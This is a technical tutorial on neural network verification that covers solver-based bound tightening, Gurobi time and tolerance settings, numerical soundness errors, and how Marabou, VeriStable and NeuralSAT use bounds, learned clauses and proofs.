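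The meaning of an infeasible status depends on the program's constraints. If the program contains only the box and the network, every input in the box gives a feasible solution, so an infeasible result must come from an error, such as an earlier bound that is too tight. If the program also includes the negated postcondition or decisions from the search, infeasibility can be the desired proof. For example, the neuron with bias -1.25 has an output of at least 0.1 only if s is at least 1.35. The exact program has no such solution, so the query is UNSAT.

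Gurobi sometimes reports only that a program is infeasible or unbounded, without determining which. MIPVerify's documentation shows this result when the perturbation in the example above is limited to 0.03, and the result counts as proof there that no adversarial image exists. This is justified because the program minimizes the size of the perturbation, which can't be negative, so the program can't be unbounded. The result also agrees with the smallest successful perturbation, 0.0461, which is above that limit. A bounding program over a box can't be unbounded either, because the box and the ReLU constraints limit every variable.

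### Stopping once the sign is settled

A maximization can stop well before its time limit if the proved upper bound reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues used this rule. For a second-layer neuron with bias -1.75, the first LP gives an upper bound of 0.25, and splitting on the neuron of a1 lowers it to -0.25. This proves the neuron inactive after three LPs, whereas finding the exact maximum takes seven.

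Gurobi's *BestBdStop* parameter stops a MILP solve once the proved bound reaches a chosen value. The documentation recommends a small tolerance, because rounding could otherwise keep the solver running after it has met the condition. A verifier should place this tolerance on the safe side of zero. For a maximization, that means stopping at a value such as -0.00001, which also leaves some room for numerical error. Stopping at 0.00001 could give a slightly positive bound, which would not prove that the maximum is at most zero.

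Gurobi's *BestObjStop* parameter stops the solver when the incumbent reaches a chosen value. If the incumbent is positive while the solver is maximizing a neuron's pre-activation, this program cannot prove the neuron inactive, however long it runs. Stopping there saves time but leaves the proved bound looser, which can affect later layers in the same way as skipping the program. If some ReLUs in the program are relaxed, the incumbent may be a point that no real input produces. The verifier can check this by running the network on the incumbent's input values and computing the neuron's actual pre-activation.

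Both parameters lead to the same status, user objective limit. A verifier that treats this status as proof of a neuron's sign could mark the neuron as inactive just after the solver has found a positive value for it. The verifier has to check the proved bound instead.

### Choosing a budget

Suppose fast methods leave 400 neurons unstable, and the verifier solves two programs for each neuron, with a 20-second limit per program. The 800 programs take at most 16,000 seconds of solver time, or 1,000 seconds of elapsed time if 16 workers run them without idling. A 2-second limit reduces the maximum elapsed time to 100 seconds.

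The annual verification competition typically allows about 300 seconds per query. The 20-second limit could use up all of that before the main search begins, while the 2-second limit would leave at least 200 seconds. A verifier can also calculate the limit from the total time allotted to tightening. If tightening must finish within 60 seconds, each of the 800 programs can run for at most 60 × 16 / 800 = 1.2 seconds.

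These figures leave out the waiting time between layers. If the 400 neurons lie in eight layers of 50, each layer has 100 programs, which 16 workers complete in seven rounds. At 20 seconds per round, a layer takes up to 140 seconds and all eight take up to 1,120 seconds. Individual programs can also exceed their time limit, since the documentation of Gurobi's *TimeLimit* parameter says the solver may continue for a while after the limit to finish some calculations.

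The number of workers must match the hardware. In MIPVerify's example, Gurobi used all four processor threads for one program. If sixteen solvers each tried to use every thread on a 16-core machine, they would compete for the same cores, and each would make less progress before its time limit. Giving each solver one thread avoids this.

Most programs should finish well before the limit, either because they are easy or because they settle the neuron's sign early. The verifier can then give the unused time to harder programs in the same layer. If the limit is on elapsed time, a busy machine completes fewer solver steps, so the same query can produce different bounds on different runs. These bounds are all valid, but the variation makes experiments hard to repeat. Gurobi's work limit, which caps computation instead of elapsed time, reduces this variation.

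### Documented default limits

MIPVerify tightens bounds with full MILPs by default and limits each solve to 20 seconds. Gurobi has no default time limit, so a verifier that doesn't set one can spend all its time on a single neuron.

Marabou needs Gurobi for LP and MILP tightening. The documented options of its Python interface include a time limit for the whole query and another for the subproblems of its parallel mode. Those subproblems start with 5 seconds, and whenever one times out, Marabou splits it and gives the parts 1.5 times as long. None of the documented options limits the time spent on a single bounding program.

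The total running time depends on the number of programs and workers as well as the time limit for each program. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used a limit of 30 seconds per program with 512 threads.

### Iterative propagation in Marabou

Before Marabou 2.0, its developers tested a related way to spend a small amount of time on each neuron. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, called it iterative propagation. It works as follows:

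1. Choose a ReLU that could still be active or inactive.
2. Assume the status that looks easier to rule out, which is the one with the smaller part of the neuron's range.
3. Try to solve the whole query under this assumption, with a short time limit.
4. If the result is UNSAT, fix the ReLU to the other status for the rest of the verification.
5. Repeat for all remaining ReLUs until a full pass fixes none of them.

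Suppose the neuron with bias -1.25 sits in a larger network and keeps its LP range of [-2.25, 0.75]. The positive part of this range is smaller, so the method assumes that the neuron is active, which requires s to be at least 1.25. Checking a few cases shows that s never exceeds 1, so the assumption is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the neuron must be inactive.

Unlike an ordinary bounding program, each attempt includes the negated postcondition, so it can fix a ReLU that takes both statuses in the input box but only one in any counterexample. However, an attempt that times out gives no information, while a MILP stopped early may still give a tighter bound. If an attempt finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample to the original query. Wu and colleagues ignored this case because it arose only on very easy queries.

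The time limit was 2 seconds per ReLU in the main experiment, which covered 680 queries on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, aircraft taxiing and digit recognition. With a limit of one hour per query, the best configuration without iterative propagation solved 566 queries, and adding iterative propagation raised the number to 574. It slowed down easy queries and helped only with those that took more than about 500 seconds.

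Wu and colleagues then varied the time limit on 120 of these benchmarks, 40 from each application. Longer limits fixed more ReLUs and shortened the main search. Above 8 seconds per ReLU, however, iterative propagation saved no time overall, because the preprocessing used up the time saved in the search.

The 8-second threshold depends on the hardware. This test used 32 cores, while the main experiment used 8. A collision avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, so with a limit of 8 seconds per ReLU, one pass takes at most 75 seconds on 32 cores and 300 seconds on 8 cores. Keeping the pass to 75 seconds on 8 cores would require a limit of 2 seconds per ReLU. On 8 cores, the gain would therefore probably disappear at a limit below 8 seconds.

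Iterative propagation is now mainly of historical interest. Wu and colleagues' 2024 paper on Marabou 2.0 still lists it as an available analysis, but not as the default.

### Tolerances and large coefficients

So far, the guarantee that the proved bound is safe has relied on exact arithmetic. Solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so most calculations involve rounding. A solver therefore accepts a solution that satisfies each constraint to within a tolerance. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives default tolerances of 10^-6 for constraints and 10^-5 for integrality, so a binary variable may differ from 0 or 1 by up to 10^-5.

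The integrality tolerance has a larger effect when the big-M coefficients are large. The encoding limits an inactive neuron's output with h ≤ u·z. If z is 0.00001 instead of 0, the output can be as high as 0.00001·u. This is only 0.00002 with the small network's u of 2, but 0.1 with a loose upper bound of 10,000.

In *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), a discussion in Gurobi's user group, Renan Garcia describes the same effect in another model, where a variable that should have been zero could be as large as 0.045 without violating any tolerance. Coefficients of several hundred also occur in small verification problems. In MIPVerify's digit example, the largest was about 800 with interval bounds and 700 with LP bounds. If the coefficient of 800 is a big-M coefficient, it allows an error of up to 0.008. Tight neuron bounds therefore make the encoding more accurate as well as faster to solve.

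This kind of error enlarges the set of solutions, so by itself it makes a maximum too high and the bound slightly loose. In a MILP for the whole query, it can produce a false counterexample, which the verifier can detect by running the network on the proposed input.

Errors in the other direction are dangerous, because they can make a maximum too low or make a feasible program appear infeasible. The verifier may then return UNSAT when a counterexample exists, and an UNSAT result includes no proposed input to check. Bounding layer by layer can also spread the error. If an upper bound is slightly too low, the triangle or big-M constraint built from it excludes real behaviour of the network from every later program.

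### How a proved bound can be wrong

In 2025, a user described an invalid upper bound in *Is ObjBoundC ensured to be a valid bound*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum. The program maximized the value collected along a route. Gurobi returned an upper bound of 0.765637 but accepted a user-supplied solution worth 0.766293 as feasible.

A support engineer at Gurobi traced the problem to very small coefficients in the objective. The smallest was 0.00002, not much larger than the optimality tolerance of 10^-6. Tightening the tolerance to 10^-7 raised the bound to 0.766313, just above the known solution, and tightening it to 10^-9 raised the bound to 0.766412. The original bound was therefore too low by about 0.0007, more than 600 times the original tolerance. This model had about 800,000 variables, far more than most bounding programs, but the coefficients in a neuron's objective are its incoming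 weights, which can also be very small.

Gurobi does not guarantee exact results for such programs. Its documentation on tolerances and ill-conditioning says the company cannot prove mathematically that the solution to a mixed-integer program is truly optimal.

In 2026, Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* tested verifiers for numerical errors, using nine queries selected from a benchmark designed to check whether verifiers give correct answers. Tsao and Talbot gave each verifier five minutes per query. They turned off the attacks that verifiers normally use to find counterexamples before the main search, so that the attacks could not hide errors in that search.

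| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, default search on CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, default search on GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| PyRAT on CPU, with safe rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT on GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong answer was UNSAT for a query that has a counterexample, and none came from a MILP-based verifier. NeuralSAT, which uses a MILP solver for its linear constraints, answered eight queries correctly and stopped with a solver error on the ninth. α,β-CROWN had also answered the whole benchmark correctly in the 2025 competition, where it used a MILP solver together with attacks.

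Nine queries are too few to show that MILP-based verifiers are safe. Each network had one hidden layer, so errors had little chance to build up through successive bounds. The test also doesn't separate rounding from other possible causes, such as programming mistakes.

Tsao and Talbot give one example of an inaccurate result from Gurobi itself, for a system of trigonometric equations. Gurobi's solution differed from a guaranteed one by about 10^-14, far less than its stated tolerances. The invalid bound in the routing problem is more relevant to verification, because there a proved bound excludes a solution that the solver accepts.

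### Safety margins and scaling

The protection that takes the least computation is to widen every range slightly, by adding a small margin to each upper bound and subtracting it from each lower bound before the verifier uses them. With a margin of 0.0001, a neuron whose computed upper bound is -0.00005 is still treated as unstable, because its widened upper bound is 0.00005.

Margins take almost no time to apply, but they add up. If a neuron receives 200 inputs with weights of magnitude 0.5, and the range of each input grows by 0.0001 at each end, interval arithmetic can widen the neuron's range by 0.01 at each end. A margin also guarantees a sound bound only if it exceeds the solver's actual error. In the routing problem, even a margin 100 times the tolerance would have been too small.

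Scaling the objective can reduce the solver's error. The support engineer recommended multiplying the routing objective by 1,000 so that its coefficients are large compared with the tolerance. A verifier can do the same for a neuron with very small weights, then divide the resulting bound by 1,000.

Tightening the optimality tolerance also worked in that case, although Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* says that changing tolerances generally doesn't help with numerical problems. The engineer warned that a tolerance of 10^-9 gives a more reliable upper bound but may make the best solution's optimality less reliable. This is acceptable for a bounding program, which only needs the bound.

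### Recomputing a bound from the dual weights

For an LP, the verifier can obtain a guaranteed bound without relying on the solver's arithmetic. Since any non-negative dual weights give a valid bound, it can take the weights from the solver, set any negative ones to zero, and add up the weighted constraints itself. If the result doesn't match the objective, it bounds the difference using the variables' known ranges.

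For the maximum of s, the ideal dual weights are 1 for each of four constraints. Suppose the solver returns 0.999999 for the last one, h3 ≥ x1. The weighted constraints then add up to

h1 + h2 - 1.999999·h3 ≤ 2 + 0.000001·x1.

The left side differs from s by 0.000001·h3. Subtracting that amount from both sides gives

s ≤ 2 + 0.000001·x1 - 0.000001·h3.

Since x1 is at most 1 and h3 is at least 0, s is at most 2.000001. The solver's error loosens the bound slightly, but the bound is still valid.

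The verifier must also control rounding in its own calculation, which it can do with directed rounding, where every upper bound is rounded up and every lower bound down. It has to recompute the slopes of the triangles from the network's weights and the earlier bounds, with the same control of rounding. This takes roughly one pass through the constraints, much less work than solving the LP.

An infeasible LP allows a similar check, in which the weighted constraints add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ -1, instead of a bound on an objective. Marabou's proof certificates use this principle for the subproblems of its search.

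A MILP is harder to check because its proved bound depends on every subproblem the solver closed. The solver normally doesn't return the dual weights for all of them, and it may have added cutting planes or simplified the model before the search. A verifier can instead split the cases itself and check an LP for each one. For s, checking the four LPs from the splits on a1 and a2 confirms the upper bound of 1. This is practical for a few binary variables, but 20 of them have more than a million combinations. A verifier that prunes the tree would need far fewer LPs, but it would be much slower than a commercial solver.

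### Exact and fully rounded arithmetic

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing each number as a fraction. The numerators and denominators can grow very long during a solve, which takes more time and memory. A verifier can reduce both by solving in floating point first and using exact fractions only to check the dual weights.

Directed rounding throughout the verification is also slow. PyRAT supports it on CPUs, where it answered only one of Tsao and Talbot's nine queries within five minutes. They attribute this to the time spent repeatedly switching the processor between rounding up and rounding down. PyRAT's GPU version cannot control rounding this way, and it gave the two wrong answers in the table.

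Tsao and Talbot built JET to combine safe rounding with the speed of a GPU. It computes ranges by interval arithmetic and splits the input box until it finds a counterexample or rules one out in every part. If a part is still undecided when it becomes too small to split, JET returns "unknown". It made no errors in the test but settled only two queries, both among the smallest. Its interval ranges are also much looser than those from bounding programs.

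## Running the programs inside an SMT verifier's search

A tighter bound saves work in an SMT-style search by removing case splits and restricting the LP that the verifier solves at each node of the search tree. The verifier must track where each bound holds, because a bound that is correct in one branch can be wrong in another.

### From Gurobi to the search tree

Take the second-layer neuron with bias -2.25 in the small network, which back-substitution leaves unstable. When Gurobi lowers its upper bound to -0.25, the verifier does three things:

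1. It stores the new bound and marks the neuron as inactive.
2. It removes the neuron from the candidates for case splits.
3. It sets the neuron's output to zero in its own LP, in place of the triangle.

Without the new bound, the search might split on this neuron in many branches and have to refute the impossible active case each time.

A tighter bound restricts the verifier's LP even if the neuron remains unstable. For the neuron with bias -1.25, Gurobi's bounds reduce the largest gap in the triangle from 1.14 to 0.56, so the verifier may reach a contradiction after fewer decisions.

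Marabou handles both kinds of change by updating bounds. For each ReLU, its preprocessor adds a nonnegative variable d = h - a. Marabou sets the upper bound of d to zero to make the neuron active, or the upper bound of h to zero to make it inactive. The equations stay the same, so the simplex solver doesn't have to rebuild its table of them after a split. Wu and colleagues report that this cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half.

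### Where a bound holds

Root tightening solves the bounding programs once, before the search. If the programs contain only the input box and the network, their bounds hold at every node of the search tree, and the verifier can simplify the query permanently. For example, Marabou's preprocessor deletes a ReLU constraint once the bounds rule out one of its two linear pieces.

Node tightening solves programs again at a subproblem, adding the decisions made so far as constraints. For example, the neuron with bias -1.75 is unstable at the root, but its upper bound falls to -0.25 once the search has fixed the neuron of a1 as either active or inactive, so neither branch has to split on it.

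A node bound holds at that node and everywhere below it, where the same decisions still apply, but it may be wrong elsewhere. Suppose the query is whether the neuron with bias -0.5 can output at least 0.3, and the verifier first fixes the neurons of a1 and a2 as active. The LP shows that s is at most 0, so the neuron with bias -0.5 is inactive and the verifier closes the branch. It then backtracks and fixes the neuron of a2 as inactive. This branch contains the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1, where the output is 0.5. If the verifier still treated the neuron with bias -0.5 as inactive, it would miss this counterexample and could answer UNSAT.

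When it backtracks, the verifier therefore has to restore

- the earlier bounds of every variable,
- the earlier status of every ReLU,
- the triangles and big-M coefficients in any Gurobi model it reuses, since they contain the neurons' bounds,
- any record of which decisions a bound depends on.

The verifier can keep the root bounds. It can also keep the last corner the simplex solver reached, because the next solve uses it only as a starting point.

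Marabou 2.0 stores bounds and ReLU statuses in data structures that are tied to the search depth and automatically restore their earlier contents when the search returns to a shallower level. A verifier can instead give each open subproblem its own copy of the assignment, so that nothing has to be undone. This suits a search that works on many subproblems at once.

Some results also carry over from the children to their parent. If the verifier has proved an upper bound at both children of a node, the larger of the two bounds holds at the parent. For the neuron with bias -1.75, the upper bound is -0.25 at both children, so the neuron is inactive at the root as well. A MILP solver lowers its proved bound in the same way.

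### Adding the negated output property

A verifier can also include the negated postcondition in its bounding programs, as Ehlers did in Planet. The resulting bounds hold only for counterexamples, the inputs in the box that violate the property.

Suppose the small network has two second-layer neurons, P with bias -0.5 and Q with bias -0.25, and its output y is the sum of theirs. The property to verify is that y stays below 1.5. Since s is at most 1, y is at most 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so the property holds. Over the box, both neurons are unstable, and the LP bounds are [-1.5, 1.5] for P and [-1.25, 1.75] for Q.

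Now the verifier adds the condition y ≥ 1.5 to the programs and minimizes each pre-activation again:

1. The upper edges of the two triangles limit y to about 1.083·(s + 1), so s must be at least 0.385. The pre-activation of Q is then at least 0.135, and Q is active. P has a lower bound of -0.115 and is still unstable.
2. With Q active and a smaller triangle for P, the LP requires s to be at least 1.093. P is then active too.
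3. With both neurons active, y equals 2·s - 0.75, so s must be at least 1.125.

The search now has to split only on first-layer neurons and never splits on P or Q. Once it has fixed the neurons of a1 and a2, the LP limits s to at most 1 in every branch, so the query is UNSAT.

At x1 = x2 = 0, however, s is 0 and both P and Q are inactive. This is consistent with the result, because y is 0 there and the input is not a counterexample. The verifier may treat P and Q as active while it answers this query, but it must not report these bounds as the neurons' ranges over the box.

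When the programs include the output condition, a single pass from the inputs to the outputs is not enough to find the best LP bounds, because a better bound on one neuron can tighten others in earlier layers. Each program must also contain all the layers up to the output, so programs for early neurons grow the most.

Sampling is less useful for skipping programs that include the output condition. Even if samples show a neuron both active and inactive, such a program might still stabilize it, unless the samples are counterexamples, in which case the query is already answered.

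Bounds that include the output condition are also harder to reuse. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) allows a second query to reuse learned clauses, which are combinations of decisions that a verifier has ruled out, if the query covers the same network and its input and output conditions are at least as strict as those of the first. The same rule applies to bounds, so those computed for y ≥ 1.5 remain valid for y ≥ 1.6, but not for y ≥ 1.

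For a classifier with ten labels, a counterexample may give any of nine wrong labels the highest score. The verifier can compute one set of bounds over the box and share it among all nine cases, or compute a tighter set for each case, which requires solving up to nine times as many programs.

### Marabou's analyses and its use of Gurobi

Marabou 2.0's search works on a list of linear and ReLU constraints. A separate component, the network-level reasoner, reconstructs the network's layers from these constraints and computes neuron bounds with one of seven analyses.

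| Analysis | How it finds bounds | External solver |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Adds up the extremes of each term | no |
| Symbolic propagation | Carries linear expressions forward from the inputs | no |
| DeepPoly/CROWN (default) | Back-substitution | no |
| LP-based tightening | Solves an LP for each bound | yes |
| Forward-backward analysis | Also carries information back from later layers | yes |
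| MILP-based tightening | Solves a MILP for each bound | yes |
| Iterative propagation | Tries to refute one status of each ReLU | yes |

According to Wu and colleagues, the reasoner runs whenever the search reaches a new state. It starts from the latest bounds and immediately returns any improvement to the search. Back-substitution is fast enough to run this often. But on a collision avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, LP tightening could require up to 600 programs per search node, or 600,000 for a search of 1,000 nodes. Wu and colleagues mention no exception for the solver-based analyses, so a user who selects one should check how often it actually runs.

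Two classes connect Marabou to Gurobi. *MILPEncoder* translates the current constraints, with each ReLU either encoded exactly or relaxed, and *GurobiWrapper* builds the model and calls the solver. Marabou uses this connection in three ways:

- to tighten neuron bounds with the analyses above;
- to solve the LPs inside DeepSoI, the default procedure at each search state, which looks for a point in the relaxation that violates the ReLU constraints as little as possible;
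- to solve the whole query as one MILP.

Marabou's README recommends building with Gurobi for the best running time, because Gurobi then replaces the slower built-in simplex solver in the search. This build can therefore use Gurobi throughout the search while still computing its neuron bounds with back-substitution.

In the third use, the `--milp` mode, Marabou preprocesses the query, tightens the bounds, and passes the full encoding to Gurobi, which does all the case splitting. Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries. The bounds still matter because they become the big-M coefficients in the encoding, but Marabou runs no SMT search in this mode.

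Isac's July 2026 tutorial, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, lists several current command-line options. The table combines them with options from Marabou's other documentation.

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `-DENABLE_GUROBI=ON` | Builds Marabou with Gurobi |
| `--milp`, or `solveWithMILP` in Python | Gives the whole query to Gurobi; off by default |
| `--branch` | Sets the rule for choosing splits, such as `polarity` or `babsr` |
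| `--snc` with `--num-workers` | Divides the query among parallel workers; off by default |
| `--prove-unsat` | Produces a proof of an UNSAT answer; incompatible with `--snc` |

Marabou's online Python documentation lists no option for choosing LP or MILP tightening, but Isac calls that documentation outdated, so the option list in the installed version is a safer guide.

### VeriStable's Stabilize step

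VeriStable solves bounding programs during the search, but only for selected neurons. It extends NeuralSAT, introduced in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023). NeuralSAT uses DPLL(T), the standard design of SMT solvers. One component chooses neuron statuses, and another checks whether the choices so far are compatible with the network and the query. This check mainly uses back-substitution.

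Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, add a procedure called Stabilize before this check. At a given search state, it works as follows:

1. Build a MILP from the network, the property and the current partial assignment, with neuron bounds from back-substitution. Neurons that already have a status need no case distinction.
2. List the neurons that have no status yet.
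3. Sort them by how close either of their bounds is to zero.
4. Keep the first k neurons.
5. Tighten their bounds in parallel with Gurobi. For each neuron, start with the bound closer to zero, and skip the other if the neuron is now stable.

The ranking favours neurons that a small improvement in their bounds would stabilize. In the small network, back-substitution gives upper bounds of 0.75, 1.75 and 2.5 for the neurons with biases -2.25, -1.25 and -0.5, and each neuron's lower bound is at least as far from zero as its upper bound. With k = 1, Stabilize would choose the neuron with bias -2.25, the only one of the three that the LP can stabilize. The ranking can also pick neurons that no program can stabilize, because a bound close to zero may already be exact.

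Duong and colleagues illustrate the step on a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. Back-substitution gives the two neurons in the second hidden layer ranges of [-0.42, 0.16] and [-0.16, 0.9].

- For the first neuron, the upper bound is closer to zero. It falls from 0.16 to 0.09, which is not enough, so the lower bound is next and rises from -0.42 to -0.3. The neuron stays unstable.
- For the second neuron, the lower bound is closer to zero. It rises from -0.16 to 0, which makes the neuron stably active. Its upper bound stays at 0.9.

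The search now covers three neurons instead of four. Duong and colleagues describe the model as a MILP but attribute these new bounds to LP solving, so the relaxation was apparently enough in this example.

If Gurobi can't solve a program, VeriStable continues with the bounds it already has. In the experiments, k was 64 and the search could process up to 4,000 states at once. Running Stabilize at every state could require solving 4,000 × 64 × 2 = 512,000 programs in one round, so VeriStable runs it only when a separate condition is met.

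### How much stabilization contributes

VeriStable also adds two techniques from SAT solving, parallel search and restarts. It expands many nodes of the search tree at once, and when the search grows too large, it starts over with a different order of splits, keeping only the learned clauses.

Duong and colleagues tested combinations of the three techniques on 51 hard queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of 900 seconds per query. Queries that timed out count as 900 seconds in the averages.

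| Configuration | Queries solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, without the additions | 4 | 867 s |
| Stabilization | 6 | 833 s |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| Parallel search and stabilization | 38 | 431 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s |

The twelvefold increase, from 4 to 48 queries, comes from combining all three techniques. Stabilization adds only two queries on its own, 24 when added to parallel search, and 31 when added to parallel search and restarts. Duong and colleagues explain that stable neurons make the tree narrower, so a parallel search covers a larger share of it at each step.

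Stabilization took a noticeable share of the running time. It fixed few neurons on average, though the number varied widely, and it was most effective early in the search. Fixing a neuron early also saves the most splitting, because a neuron fixed near the root needs no split in any branch below. A verifier with limited time should therefore solve most of its bounding programs at the root and the first few levels.

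The choice of queries favours VeriStable over some of its competitors. Duong and colleagues generated 608 queries and removed every one that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, another leading verifier, solved within 200 seconds. They then dropped 39 of the remaining 90 because no verifier could solve them. Of the final 51, VeriStable solved 48, α,β-CROWN 40 and MN-BaB 20. On the four benchmarks from the annual competition, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each verified 392 properties.

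This selection matters less when comparing VeriStable's own configurations, which all ran on the same 51 queries. That comparison is good evidence that solving programs for a few neurons during the search can help on hard queries. It doesn't show whether the programs need integer variables, or whether a better version of back-substitution would fix the same neurons in less time.

### NeuralSAT in 2025 and 2026

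VeriStable's techniques are now part of NeuralSAT. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists neuron stability, parallel search and restarts as that year's additions to the tool. *NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) reports that the tool rose from fourth place in the 2023 competition to second in 2024. The fourth place was partly due to programming errors that produced wrong answers. The developers say they have since fixed these errors.

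NeuralSAT also did well in later tests, including Tsao and Talbot's test of numerical errors. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran it on 180 queries about collision avoidance networks, with a limit of 90 minutes each. It solved all 180, while the proof-producing version of Marabou solved 127. None of these results isolates the effect of stabilization.

### Learned clauses need reasons

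When an SMT-style verifier closes a branch, it can learn a conflict clause, which rules out the combination of decisions that caused the contradiction. Unlike a node bound, the clause holds throughout the query, so the verifier can keep it after backtracking or restarting. The fewer decisions the clause involves, the more useful it is.

Return to the query y ≥ 1.5, where every counterexample needs s to be at least 1.125. Suppose the network also has an unrelated unstable neuron r, and the search has fixed r and the neurons of a1 and a2 as active. The following constraints give a contradiction:

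- h1 = x1 + x2, from the decision on a1, with weight 1;
- h2 = x1 - x2, from the decision on a2, with weight 1;
- -h3 ≤ -x1, from the triangle of h3, with weight 2.

They add up to h1 + h2 - 2·h3 ≤ 0, so s can't reach 1.125. Weights that produce a contradiction in this way are called Farkas multipliers. The decision on r has weight zero, so the verifier can leave it out and learn the clause that the neurons of a1 and a2 are never both active in a counterexample. This clause also rules out the corresponding branch with r inactive.

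If Gurobi returns only 0 as the upper bound on s, the verifier can't determine which decisions the bound depends on. To be safe, the clause must then include all three decisions, and the search must refute the same combination again when r is inactive. In a branch 30 decisions deep, such a clause excludes only the branch the verifier has just closed.

For an LP, the verifier can get the dual weights from Gurobi and pick out the decisions with nonzero weight. It must also trace the bounds inside the constraints. If a triangle contains an upper bound found after an earlier decision, that decision belongs in the clause too. This method rarely works for a MILP bound, because Gurobi normally doesn't return the weights for its subproblems.

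PICID automates this tracing. It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver. Whenever Marabou closes a branch, PICID looks up the bounds that the Farkas multipliers use and traces each one back through the bounds it was derived from until it reaches the original query or a decision. It drops intermediate results that the contradiction doesn't need, using a variant of the method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025). According to Isac and colleagues, earlier verifiers either learned long clauses or called a solver again to shorten them.

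### Proofs and external bounds

The same weights can serve as a proof for someone who doesn't trust the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build a proof tree for an UNSAT answer. The tree mirrors the search tree, and each leaf contains Farkas multipliers that prove that its constraints contradict one another. A separate program can check the tree with simple arithmetic.

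Every tightened bound that the proof uses also needs a justification. Marabou stores one set of weights for each variable's lower bound and one for its upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound improves. Some bounds follow from the shape of a ReLU instead of from a sum of linear constraints. Marabou records these as lemmas, each with the rule that produced it. A lemma is valid only at its own node and that node's descendants. When the search backtracks, Marabou restores the earlier bounds and their weights.

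On collision avoidance networks, Marabou produced proofs for 113 UNSAT answers, and the extra bookkeeping increased the running time by 5.7% on average. Of 1.46 million leaves, 77 failed the check, but an SMT solver with exact arithmetic confirmed that all 77 were contradictory. Isac, Barrett and colleagues switched off the unsupported tightening methods for these experiments, so the 5.7% may not include the time those methods would have saved.

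In Marabou 2.0, proof production still supports only some of the features, and the 2026 tutorial confirms that split-and-conquer mode isn't one of them. PICID supports parallel solving with proofs, but leaves out back-substitution and similar methods because their results are hard to prove. PICID also doesn't cover Marabou's preprocessing, so its proofs assume any bounds found there.

The comparison with NeuralSAT on the 180 collision avoidance queries shows what this restriction costs.

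| Verifier | UNSAT answers | Proofs fully checked |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with standard-format proofs | 82 | 82 |
| PICID, 16 cores | 110 | 98 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 |

NeuralSAT settled the most queries, but 55 of its UNSAT answers came without a proof, and the checker ran out of time or memory on another 22. Its proofs also contain less detail. Isac and colleagues explain that NeuralSAT's checker has to repeatedly call a MILP solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, so the check can have the same rounding errors as the verifier. PICID's checker uses exact arithmetic and took about 17 minutes per proof on average, compared with 47 minutes for NeuralSAT's.

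Tighter bounds could also make proofs shorter. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits. An LP bound at the root needs only one set of weights to justify it, and if it fixes a neuron, no branch of the proof has to cover both cases for that neuron. A MILP bound avoids the same splits, but justifying it takes a separate proof tree, so the whole proof gets shorter only if the bound removes more cases from the search than that tree adds.

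## Judging whether the cost is repaid by a smaller search tree

Solving a program for each neuron reduces the total running time only if it takes less time than it saves in the search. Many experiments report just one side of this comparison, such as how much tighter the bounds are or how much faster the search runs. To judge whether tightening was worthwhile, a user needs both the time spent on the programs and the time saved in the search, measured on the same hardware.

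### The break-even test

Let T be the time spent on tightening. Without tightening, the search visits N0 nodes and spends c0 seconds on each. With tightening, it visits N1 nodes and spends c1 seconds on each. Tightening pays if

T < (N0 - N1)·c0 + N1·(c0 - c1).

The first term is the time saved on nodes the search no longer visits, and the second is the time saved or lost on the nodes that remain.

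Suppose tightening takes 300 seconds and each node in the search tree takes 0.05 seconds, with or without the tighter bounds. Tightening then saves time overall only if it removes more than 6,000 nodes. If the original tree has 4,000 nodes, the search takes 200 seconds without tightening, so even the best bounds can't save time. With 100,000 nodes, the search takes 5,000 seconds, and removing 6% of them offsets the time spent on tightening.

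The time per node can matter as much as the number of nodes. Tightening makes more neurons stable, and stable neurons need no triangle relaxation, so the LP at each node gets smaller. If this lowers the time per node from 0.05 to 0.04 seconds, tightening reduces the total time on the tree with 100,000 nodes even if it removes none of them. If solving programs at every node instead raises the time per node from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds, the tree has to shrink by more than 90% for the total time to fall.

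When tightening runs in parallel, its wall-clock time can understate the computation it uses. If 16 workers solve bounding programs for 300 seconds, they use 4,800 seconds of processor time. If the search could have used the same workers, each taking 0.05 seconds per node, they would have visited 96,000 nodes in those 300 seconds. The tightening therefore has to save 96,000 nodes to make up for the time it takes, rather than the 6,000 that a single worker would have visited.

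When queries have a time limit, the number of queries a verifier finishes matters more than the time it saves. If the limit is 300 seconds and tightening takes 20, the remaining 280 seconds are enough for 5,600 nodes at 20 nodes per second. A query with a 100,000-node tree still times out unless tightening removes more than 94% of the nodes. A query that would have finished in 290 seconds without tightening now times out if tightening saves less than 10 seconds of search. Tightening can therefore speed up the average query without increasing the number of queries solved.

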